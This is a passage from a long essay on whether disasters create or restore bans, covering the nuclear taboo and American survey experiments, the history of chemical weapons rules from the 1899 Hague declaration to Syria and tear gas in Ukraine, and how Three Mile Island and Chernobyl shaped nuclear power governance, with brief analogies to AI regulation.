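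The reaction to the neutron bomb doesn't fit well with the idea that people objected to nuclear weapons only because they were useless. The bomb produces less blast and more radiation than other nuclear weapons of its size, so NATO could have used it to stop Soviet tanks with less damage to nearby towns. If uselessness were the only objection, people should have preferred it. Instead, it caused an international outcry in 1977 and 1978, because opponents feared that a more usable bomb would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. President Carter decided not to produce it. President Reagan reversed that decision in 1981, but kept the weapons in the United States.

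The political scientist T. V. Paul offered a third explanation in a 2009 book, arguing that there is a *tradition* of non-use rather than a taboo. Leaders worry that using nuclear weapons would ruin their country's reputation and encourage others to do the same. Each year without use makes the first breach more damaging. The tradition is a kind of norm, but leaders can follow it without thinking that use is wrong, and they still weigh the advantages and disadvantages.

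To tell a tradition from a taboo, we need to know what leaders thought as well as what they did. Vietnam is useful because two administrations fought the same war with the same weapons. Rusk and McNamara sound like people observing a taboo, but Richard Nixon does not. In April 1972 Nixon talked to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, about using a nuclear bomb on North Vietnam. Tannenwald reads this as bluster, because both men knew that other people's beliefs constrained them even if they did not share those beliefs. Nixon's restraint therefore fits Paul's account better, although it depended on many other people holding to a taboo.

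These explanations are compatible. A leader can think that a nuclear strike would be immoral, dangerous and not very useful, and in most crises nobody has had to find out which objection was decisive.

### What Americans say they would support

In the last 15 years, researchers have tried to separate the motives by changing the facts of an imaginary crisis. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to suppose that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory. The president could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, and about as many civilians would die either way. The nuclear attack always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional attack's chance varied from 90 to 45 percent.

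When the attacks were equally likely to work, only about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear one. About half preferred it when it was twice as likely to work, so their aversion was much weaker than a taboo. Those who opposed a nuclear strike seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow, which is much closer to Paul's tradition.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated Truman's choice in a July 2015 survey of a representative sample of Americans. In the scenario, as described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and gets stuck. It can march on Tehran and lose another 20,000, or bomb Mashhad to shock the Iranian government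 into surrendering.

| Attack on Mashhad | Preferred it to continuing the invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 47.7% |

About 59 percent said they would approve if the president ordered either nuclear strike, even if they preferred another option. When the researchers added a peace deal that would let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power, 41.1 percent chose the deal, but 40.3 percent still chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans had accepted neither the nuclear taboo nor a strong rule against killing civilians.

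The first two rows of the table do show some aversion to nuclear weapons as such. Support was 11 points lower when the bomb was nuclear, even though the same number of civilians would die in both cases. That difference is small, given how many people describe using nuclear weapons as unthinkable.

### Replies and later surveys

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these studies use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes or context. They based their own experiment on statements Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. Their objection is fair, because people who read about an imaginary war do not hear from generals who disagree, allies who threaten to leave or opponents who call the strike a crime. Participants in the earlier studies also learned how many people would die, which no president could know. Larkin and Goddard point to evidence that people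 may give more weight to humanitarian concerns when a survey makes the consequences under international law more prominent.

But real wars also create fear and hatred that a survey cannot reproduce, so Sagan and Valentino considered theirs a conservative test of how willing Americans would be to kill civilians.

Later experiments have mostly found the same lack of a firm prohibition. In surveys in the United States and India described by Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear strikes, depending on the scenario, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried them out. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so nuclear retaliation was not a concern.

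In the largest recent test, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues gave 2,957 Americans versions of the Iran scenario in autumn 2024. The versions differed in how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued, and in whether a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

When the scenario did not mention soldiers' deaths, about one person in seven preferred the nuclear strike, whether it was the smaller or the larger one. With 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth did. With 40,000 at risk, 50 percent preferred the smaller strike and 35.9 percent the larger one. People who supported harsh punishments such as the death penalty were much more willing to use the bomb. Among the most punitive, more than 40 percent would have killed 100,000 or 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers.

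This is strong evidence that most people do not follow an absolute rule, which would not weaken as more soldiers were put at risk. But at least half the respondents still refused in every version. Support with 40,000 soldiers at risk was a little lower than Sagan and Valentino had found with 20,000. That may not mean attitudes changed, because the later survey used a somewhat different story and paid online volunteers, roughly half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The taboo may be real for a large minority of Americans and nearly absent for others.

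Americans' declining approval of the 1945 bombings may not reflect a deep moral change. In 2015, only 46 percent told pollsters that bombing Japan had been right, down from 85 percent. But Japan is now an ally, and Americans no longer have sons among the soldiers Truman hoped to save. When Americans were asked to imagine a similar choice today, a majority approved of using the bomb.

### What the public's answers can show about leaders

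In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon, so these surveys of the public can't directly measure the president's restraint.

They do show that a president who wanted to use the bomb in such a war might not face much public opposition. That undermines one explanation of the taboo's effect, which is that leaders fear such opposition. Eisenhower, for example, held back partly because he thought half of Americans opposed his nuclear policy. But a leader who believes voters would object may hold back even if the belief is wrong.

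Leaders may also be more cautious than the public. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out international crises, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. Like survey respondents, the players bore no real responsibility, but they knew much more about the likely consequences than most respondents do.

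In the recent survey, Slovic and colleagues later let everyone choose between the two nuclear strikes and the ground war. Among those who had at first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million people, overall support for using the bomb rose once they could choose the one that would kill 100,000. The smaller strike looked better by comparison. The same might well be true for leaders, since military advisers usually give presidents several options, and a terrible plan could make a less terrible one seem moderate.

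### Recent threats and the possibility of a violation

Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It did not use them even that autumn, when its army was retreating and a small nuclear weapon might have seemed tempting. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed both the use and the threat of nuclear weapons, and the G20 countries, including Russia, signed a declaration that called both "inadmissible". Disapproval from Russia's most important partner is good evidence of a norm. But the United States also privately warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, so deterrence may have been the main reason Russia held back. In November 2024 Russia formally widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

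Nuclear arms control treaties are weakening too. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, although the energy secretary soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. More than 70 countries have joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has.

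Technology may do more damage to the taboo than the loss of treaties. The United States, Russia and China have all invested in smaller and more accurate nuclear weapons. Larkin and Goddard report that some strategists think the United States needs such weapons to make its threats believable, while others think leaders will be more willing to use a bomb that could destroy a command center without destroying the city around it. A leader could present a small nuclear strike as the humane choice if the alternative was a long conventional war. Dulles made much the same argument in 1957 and lost, but the weapons then were far less precise.

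If someone used a nuclear weapon, the taboo might survive. Tannenwald thinks much would depend on who used it and how other countries responded. Governments could treat an attack by terrorists as an outrage that confirmed the taboo, especially if they didn't respond with nuclear weapons. A deliberate attack by a major power would threaten the taboo much more. People would ask whether the country's survival had been at stake, how many civilians had died and whether the attack had achieved its purpose.

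The tradition of non-use that Paul describes would probably survive a nuclear attack less well than a taboo would, because it rests on an unbroken record. But even a nuclear taboo is more fragile than the taboo on incest, which many people have broken without weakening it, partly because most cases stay private and millions of others still condemn incest. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and everyone would know about a nuclear attack at once. If the attack succeeded and the attacker escaped serious punishment, other governments might conclude that they could do the same.

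### Whether the restraint is durable

The restraint has held several times when using nuclear weapons seemed likely to bring an advantage. In 1958 American military chiefs expected to need nuclear strikes on China to defend islands held by Taiwan, but Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional weapons. Israel also treated its nuclear weapons as a last resort in 1973, when some of its leaders feared for the country's survival. But no nuclear power has faced outright defeat on its own territory that only a nuclear strike could prevent. The surveys suggest that many citizens would support a nuclear strike in much less desperate circumstances.

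The nuclear taboo has lasted even as living memory of the bombings has faded. By March 2025 fewer than 100,000 officially recognized survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still alive, and their average age was over 86. Almost everyone who now commands a nuclear arsenal was born after 1945. Restraint grew stronger as the bombings receded, which is the opposite of what usually happens after a disaster. That makes sense if the restraint came mostly from later campaigns, crises and agreements. If so, losing those agreements could matter more than the deaths of the last witnesses.

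Nobody knows whether the nuclear taboo would survive a violation. The drug laws and the ozone treaty have both outlasted cheating, but no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The 81-year record is impressive, and each further year makes a first breach more shocking, but governments have no experience of restoring the rule after someone breaks it.

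## Whether gas warfare in 1915 created the ban on chemical weapons

On April 22, 1915, German troops released chlorine gas on French soldiers near the Belgian town of Ypres. In 1993, governments signed a treaty that prohibits chemical weapons altogether, and 193 countries now belong to it. The horror of 1915 did not necessarily produce this ban, which came 78 years later.

Governments had already banned gas shells in 1899, before the attacks of 1915. They have broken the rules against gas many times since, so gas is a better test than nuclear weapons of whether a norm can survive violations.

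### A ban on a weapon nobody had

At a peace conference in The Hague in July 1899, 27 countries agreed not to use shells designed only to spread poisonous gas, according to *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*. No army had such shells yet, so the countries were giving up very little, as with the ban on blinding lasers a century later. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't expect it to matter.

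The idea also drew on soldiers' centuries-old contempt for poison, and the same conference prohibited poisoned weapons with hardly any discussion. The American delegate Alfred Mahan, a naval officer, still rejected the ban on gas shells. He saw no sense in forbidding armies to choke men with gas when navies could sink a ship at night and drown hundreds of sailors.

The ban had large gaps. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* covered only projectiles and applied only to wars between countries that had joined. It lapsed if a country that had not joined entered the war.

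### Ypres and the race that followed

Both sides had tried tear gas in the first months of the First World War, with little effect. At Ypres, the Germans released about 150 tons of chlorine from nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry it into the French trenches. Soldiers suffocated or fled, leaving a gap several miles wide, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it. The Allies reported 5,000 deaths, but later historians have put the number closer to 1,000.

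German officials argued that a gas cylinder was not a projectile. According to Price and Tannenwald, the officials also said that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery.

The British commander asked London the next day for the means to retaliate with gas. Britain released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and some of it drifted back over British troops. Chemists on both sides then developed phosgene, which was deadlier than chlorine, and mustard gas, which blistered skin and could blind. By the usual estimate, gas had caused about 1.3 million casualties by 1918, including about 90,000 deaths. Those deaths were around 1 percent of all military deaths in the war.

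The Hague declaration had some effect even then. Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) notes that Britain and France at first forbade lethal gas shells, which the declaration clearly covered. France permitted phosgene shells only in February 1916, when it seemed about to lose Verdun. The head of the French chemical service later claimed that he had waited until the Germans fired something comparably toxic, though he had an obvious motive to say so.

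A few months of hesitation over shells is not much restraint. In the short run, the first big gas attack led to acceleration.

### How the ban came back

Price argues that horror at the effects of gas does not explain why governments renewed the ban after the war. Governments did not ban artillery, which had killed far more people. Gas was also less likely than other weapons to kill the soldiers it hit. About 2 percent of American gas casualties died, compared with roughly a quarter of those hit by bullets and shells.

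Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that three things mattered more than the gas warfare of 1915: the earlier ban, a series of political accidents, and the way people came to treat gas as a mark of uncivilized conduct.

After 1918, the American and British gas services exaggerated the danger of gas to avoid being shut down, and chemical companies did the same to win tariffs against foreign competitors. In March 1921 the *New York Times* reported, based on material circulated by the American gas service, that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. The lobbyists hoped to frighten governments into spending money on gas, but opponents of gas repeated the same scare stories, and the public concluded that governments should get rid of it.

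At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, ignored them and proposed a complete ban on its use. According to Price and Tannenwald, Hughes was prepared to back down if anyone strongly objected. Nobody did, because the delegates thought they were merely repeating the promise of 1899, and because their countries could still prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats copied its clause on gas into the Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925.

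The protocol prohibited using chemical or biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Many countries also reserved the right to stop observing it if an enemy broke it first, so in practice they had promised only not to use the weapons first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. During the 1926 debate, Senator David Reed complained that it would force American soldiers to stab and shoot a "savage race" instead of blinding them "for an hour or so".

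Price argues convincingly that the ban could easily have failed, but probably understates the importance of Ypres. Newspaper readers could believe that three drops could kill because they had seen photographs of blinded soldiers, and without gas warfare there would have been no gas services to lobby for. Ypres created the material that campaigners and lobbyists used, even if it did not determine how they used it.

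### Why the main powers held back in the Second World War

Before the Second World War, many people expected it to begin with gas attacks, and Britain issued gas masks to its whole population. Yet, apart from a few small or disputed incidents, the European powers and the United States did not use gas in battle between 1939 and 1945. Germany's leaders had no objection to gas as such, since they were using it to murder Jews and other prisoners on an enormous scale.

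Perhaps gas wasn't worth using. Masks gave good protection, the weather was unreliable, and fast-moving armies didn't want to cross ground they had poisoned. But commanders knew of cases where gas could have helped. General Omar Bradley thought that even a little mustard gas on Omaha Beach might have denied the Allies their foothold in Normandy in 1944. Japanese troops on Pacific islands fought from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking Iwo Jima alone.

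Fear of retaliation explains more of the restraint in the Second World War. Roosevelt and Churchill publicly threatened to answer gas with gas. Germany had invented nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but its experts believed the Allies probably had them too, and Allied bombers could reach every German city.

Price and Tannenwald argue that the Pacific islands do not fit this explanation, because Japan could not have retaliated against the United States. However, until May 1945 a gas attack on Japanese troops might have led Germany to use gas in Europe, and Japan could always have gassed more Chinese civilians. Even so, American restraint continued after Germany's surrender removed the first of these dangers.

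They also argue that decades of treaties had set gas apart, which is why leaders feared it in particular even though both sides were willing to burn cities and risk having their own burned in return. Generals disliked a weapon they might not be allowed to use, so they neglected to train and equip their armies for it, and in 1939 no army was ready to rely on it. The norm therefore contributed to the lack of preparation that some historians offer as an alternative explanation.

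That is good evidence for a norm, but not for a taboo. In June 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, the head of the army proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they landed. One general objected that people would start to wonder whether it mattered which side won, but the government prepared to do it anyway. By the summer of 1945, American restraint was weakening too. Roosevelt, who had strongly opposed gas, was dead. Propaganda had taught Americans to despise the Japanese, and military planners were studying the use of gas in an invasion of Japan. Japan surrendered before the United States had to decide whether to use it.

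So the non-use of gas depended partly on luck, but it still strengthened the norm. At a Senate hearing in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be terrible because even Hitler had not used it, though *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* points out that nobody in the room knew why he hadn't.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Geneva Protocol by the time Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villages in December 1935. A common estimate is that gas killed or injured 15,000 people. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for invading, but they did not cover oil. It added nothing significant in response to the gas, and it lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won.

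Japan used gas in China from 1937 until 1945. Chinese sources estimate more than 2,000 attacks and around 10,000 deaths. The League of Nations condemned Japan in 1938 but took no action. Roosevelt threatened in 1942 to retaliate on China's behalf but never did. After the war, Allied prosecutors in Tokyo did not pursue the gas attacks.

Governments reacted differently when the possible victims were European. In 1936, when Britain heard only that both sides in the Spanish Civil War might be considering gas, it sent diplomats to warn them against using it.

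Price attributes the difference to the link between gas and "civilization". Since 1899 the rule had served partly to mark which countries were supposedly civilized, and those countries did not feel equally bound toward others. Before the invasion, an Italian newspaper had argued that Ethiopia was not "worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". American officers saw no lessons for themselves in a colonial war against defenseless people. This helps explain how the norm, which had never given the people of Ethiopia or China much protection, could survive among the main powers just after two large violations.

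### Iraq and Halabja

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. By 1983 it was using mustard gas to stop Iranian attacks, and it later added nerve agents. UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in March 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as the user until 1986, and it imposed no penalty. Iran suffered tens of thousands of gas casualties. Most major powers feared an Iranian victory more than the use of gas, and the United States was giving Iraq battlefield intelligence.

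On March 16, 1988, Iraqi aircraft used a mixture of gases to bomb Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops had just entered. The attack killed up to 5,000 people, most of them civilians, and injured thousands more. Photographs showed parents lying dead in the street with children in their arms.

American officials suggested that Iran was partly to blame. In May 1988 the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war without saying who had used them at Halabja. In July, when asked about gas, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, replied, "You are living on a civilized continent." The Senate voted for sanctions on Iraq that September, after further attacks on Kurds, but the Reagan administration opposed the bill and it never became law.

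Iraq eventually faced consequences, but mostly for invading Kuwait in 1990 rather than for using chemical weapons. It had to give up those weapons after losing the war that followed the invasion. In 2010, an Iraqi court sentenced the general responsible for the Halabja gas attack to death, seven years after an American-led invasion had removed the government he served.

Iraq's statements about its use of gas are the best evidence that the norm survived. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, then admitted it but claimed to support the general rule and pleaded self-defense. Germany in 1915 had defended gas as no worse than other weapons. Price and Tannenwald take this difference as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price adds that users who denied what they were doing helped to confirm that it was wrong. He is probably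 right about the belief that using gas is wrong, but Iraq kept gassing people for five years while holding that belief or pretending to.

### Why the convention took until 1993

The negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention were already near their end when the Halabja attack happened. Governments that agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 had also promised to keep working on a similar treaty for chemical weapons. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group in 1980, and from 1984 they had a draft text to negotiate.

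The main obstacle to a ban was inspection. A factory that makes pesticides can be adapted to make nerve agents, so a ban would mean little unless foreign inspectors could enter ordinary chemical plants, and the Soviet Union had long refused to let them in. Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted inspections at short notice in August 1987, seven months before the Halabja attack. Without that change, outrage over the attack could not have led to a workable treaty.

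Even afterward, the United States wanted to keep a small part of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined, and to keep the right to retaliate. It gave up both demands in May 1991, after American soldiers had spent the Gulf War expecting Iraq to gas them. Negotiators also needed time to agree on inspections with the chemical industry, which was much more cooperative than it had been in the 1920s.

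Iraq's attacks still made a difference. In 1985 a group of countries began coordinating controls on exports of the chemicals Iraq had been buying. In January 1989, less than a year after Halabja, 149 countries met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, although they did not name Iraq. Some Arab governments there insisted on linking chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament, because Israel had nuclear weapons. The attacks had shown that a poorer country could build a dangerous arsenal, which gave the great powers a selfish reason to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention. They signed it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

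| Agreement | What it prohibited | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Firing shells made only to spread gas | Gas from cylinders; wars involving countries that had not joined |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using chemical weapons in war | Making and storing them; for many members, retaliating |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, storing or using them, with inspections | Police use of tear gas |

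The convention in the last row went much further. Until then, governments had promised only to restrain their use of chemical weapons, and their laboratories went on inventing deadlier gases. Members of the convention also promised not to develop chemical weapons. By July 2023, 108 years after Ypres, they had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents they had declared.

### Syria

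On August 21, 2013, the Syrian government fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a group of rebel-held Damascus suburbs. Estimates of the dead run from several hundred to the American government's figure of 1,429. As Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line*, more than 100,000 people had already died in the Syrian civil war without the United States intervening directly. After the sarin attack, the United States threatened air strikes. Under pressure from Washington and Moscow, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and handed over about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals.

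Price (2013) wrote in October of that year that the attack was strengthening the taboo, partly because both sides in the war denied having used gas. For the next few years this looked too optimistic. Syrian forces dropped chlorine from helicopters, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, a chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people, and this time Britain and France joined the United States in striking Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, had meanwhile used its veto to end the UN inquiry that was identifying the perpetrators.

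The convention's members got around the veto. In 2018 they voted to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, say who was responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which L'Orient Today (2026) describes as unprecedented. Neither measure made Syria give up the weapons it had hidden.

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that Syria has since declared another production facility and a previously unknown ingredient for nerve agents. In August inspectors verified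 the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

The norm against chemical weapons has recovered in Syria, but the civil war did more to restore it than missile strikes or votes. The disarmament of 2013 removed most of the stockpile and probably saved many lives. It also allowed Assad to claim for 11 years that he had no chemical weapons.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

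Russia's war in Ukraine is testing the weakest part of the ban, which covers tear gas. Police in many countries use tear gas on crowds, and the United States used it in Vietnam while maintaining that this was not chemical warfare. The convention settled that argument by prohibiting tear gas as a method of warfare. Soldiers under attack can't easily tell it from something lethal and may respond with something worse. Tear gas also helps troops kill people with other weapons. Western intelligence agencies have found that Russian troops use it to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot them, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

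In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. According to Ukrainska Pravda (2024), laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed that November that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained the tear gas CS, but the OPCW did not say whose grenade it was. A Ukrainian investigation published on November 17, 2026, is the first to link such an attack to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). It rests partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents, and soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of them.

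*Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, and that officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop on November 25. Russia denies the allegations and accuses Ukraine of using gas itself. According to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026), Russia's envoy claimed that the report relied on a fabricated post.

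Russia has faced some penalties for the attacks. The United States and several European governments imposed sanctions on people and units they held responsible, and in 2023 the OPCW's members voted Russia off its executive council for the first time. None of this has stopped the attacks, so it is too early to say that the norm has recovered. Russia's denials suggest that the rule still has some force. But if an army can break it thousands of times over nearly five years with so few consequences, others may decide that tear gas is acceptable in war. Nobody has shown that Russia used nerve agents on the battlefield, so the ban on the deadliest chemical weapons may be holding even as the ban on tear gas in war weakens.

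### Gas and submarines

Fifteen days after the attack at Ypres, a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Lusitania* and killed almost 1,200 people, about as many as the chlorine probably killed. Americans were at least as outraged by the sinking. As with gas, a rule already existed. The laws of naval war required an attacker to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. The Washington treaty of 1922 restated that rule alongside the ban on gas, and governments reaffirmed it in 1936.

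It then collapsed in the Second World War. Germany soon abandoned it, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

Price's explanation doesn't easily account for this difference, because both rules had long histories, both had treaties, and people called both kinds of attack barbaric. The most obvious difference between the weapons is that submarines could cut off an island country's food and fuel, while gas rarely decided a battle. Military usefulness therefore seems to matter more than Price allows, though it can't explain why armies didn't use gas when it would have helped.

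The attack at Ypres may still have kept the 1899 ban on gas from being forgotten. The same conference prohibited dropping bombs from balloons, which hardly anyone remembers now. The gas attacks gave people a reason to revive the ban on gas and broaden it, but that happened only after the war, and it also took lobbyists, diplomats and one determined secretary of state. During the war, when restraint would have required some sacrifice, the attack mainly persuaded other armies that they needed gas too.

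An AI disaster might likewise revive an earlier agreement and help people widen it. But frontier AI is much more like the submarine than like chlorine, because governments and companies expect it to give them a decisive advantage.

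## What accidents did to nuclear power, airships and gene editing

Gas and submarines hurt people because they worked as intended, but the blackout would be an accident with a civil technology. A reactor meltdown may therefore be a better guide to the blackout's effects. Nuclear power also allows an unusually good comparison, because several countries drew different conclusions from the same reactor accidents.

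### Three Mile Island and the reactors nobody ordered

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. AI Impacts rates the harm as too small to measure, but the blog The Option Space reports that about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

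A valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to keep reactors safe, and that the industry also had to set and enforce its own standards, as Pate recounts in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*. The utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to do this.

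INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, and the companies' chief executives see how their plants compare. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO has also punished a violator. In 1988 it told the board of Philadelphia Electric, where operators had slept on duty, that the company's management was failing, and the top executives soon left.

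The utilities had selfish reasons to cooperate. They believed one more accident could ruin them all, and safer plants turned out to be more profitable. An emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, and INPO's work reduced the number of shutdowns. American reactors produced about 65 percent of their maximum output in 1978 and 90 percent in 2002.

INPO still operates even though memory of the accident has faded, but its influence over new companies is uncertain. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors has joined INPO's program for suppliers, though some of the others say they may join later. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture.

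*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that an accident at one of the largest AI companies would hurt the others, as in the nuclear industry, and that they could regulate themselves as that industry did. But most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies and lost little by sharing what they knew, while AI companies would be sharing it with competitors.

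Figures in the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, from the US government's energy statistics agency (EIA), are inconsistent with the common claim that Three Mile Island stopped reactor construction in the United States.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and 53 of the 124 cancellations came before 1979. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) lists several other causes. Electricity demand had grown by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then slowed to around 3 percent. Utilities aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates reached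 about 20 percent around 1980, which made anything that took a decade to build very expensive. Some companies had started construction with only a tenth of the design finished.

The number of working reactors in the United States kept growing after the Three Mile Island accident, from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, as companies finished the ones they had started. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident halted the fleet's growth, and note that the country had aimed for 1,000 reactors by 2000. But companies ordered only two reactors in 1978, before the accident, which was far too few to reach that target.

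The Three Mile Island accident probably did more to delay a recovery than to cause the decline. The NRC issued no full-power operating licenses in 1979 and only two in 1980, and stricter rules raised the cost of reactors under construction. Those rules and public distrust may also have discouraged new orders after interest rates fell. But Koomey and Hultman note that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, without a comparable accident. The first newly built American reactor in over 30 years began commercial operation in Georgia in July 2023.

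Three Mile Island may soon produce power again. Its undamaged reactor ran until 2019 and closed because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years, largely for data centers, and the owner is preparing to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center.

### What the Chernobyl treaties left alone

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident under pressure from Sweden. About 30 people died within three months. The World Health Organization has estimated about 9,000 additional cancer deaths, though other researchers dispute the figure.

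Soviet secrecy had exposed a gap in international law, because no treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbors of a nuclear accident. Governments adopted one on September 26, five months after the explosion. They could act so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed, employed nuclear experts and lawyers, and had the Soviet Union as a member.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a government to tell affected countries and the IAEA "forthwith" about an accident whose radiation could endanger people abroad. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and forecast how the radiation will spread. The *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lets a country ask others for help, but those countries can decline.

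Neither treaty limits how many reactors a country builds, which designs it uses or how it runs them. Both begin by calling for more cooperation in the "safe development and use of nuclear energy", so the governments that signed them were planning for more nuclear power. Neither treaty has penalties. A country can refuse to let a court or arbitrator settle disputes, and it can leave the notification treaty with a year's notice. In 1994 governments adopted a third treaty with duties on the design, siting and operation of power plants, but it didn't limit their number.

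The modest demands help explain why so many governments joined. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties to the notification treaty.

The rule was tested in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No government reported an accident. The environmental group Bellona (2017) blamed Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, and other researchers later agreed. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) analyzed ruthenium caught in air filters and found it consistent with a civilian source. Russia's state nuclear company insisted that there had been "no reportable events" at its plants, according to The Week's *Russia refutes report that nuclear accident caused 2017 radiation cloud* (2019).

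Radioactivity levels in most of Europe were too low to hurt anyone, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report the release even if Mayak was the source. Under the treaty, the government of the country where a release occurs is the first to judge whether it must be reported, though that government has the most reason to hide it.

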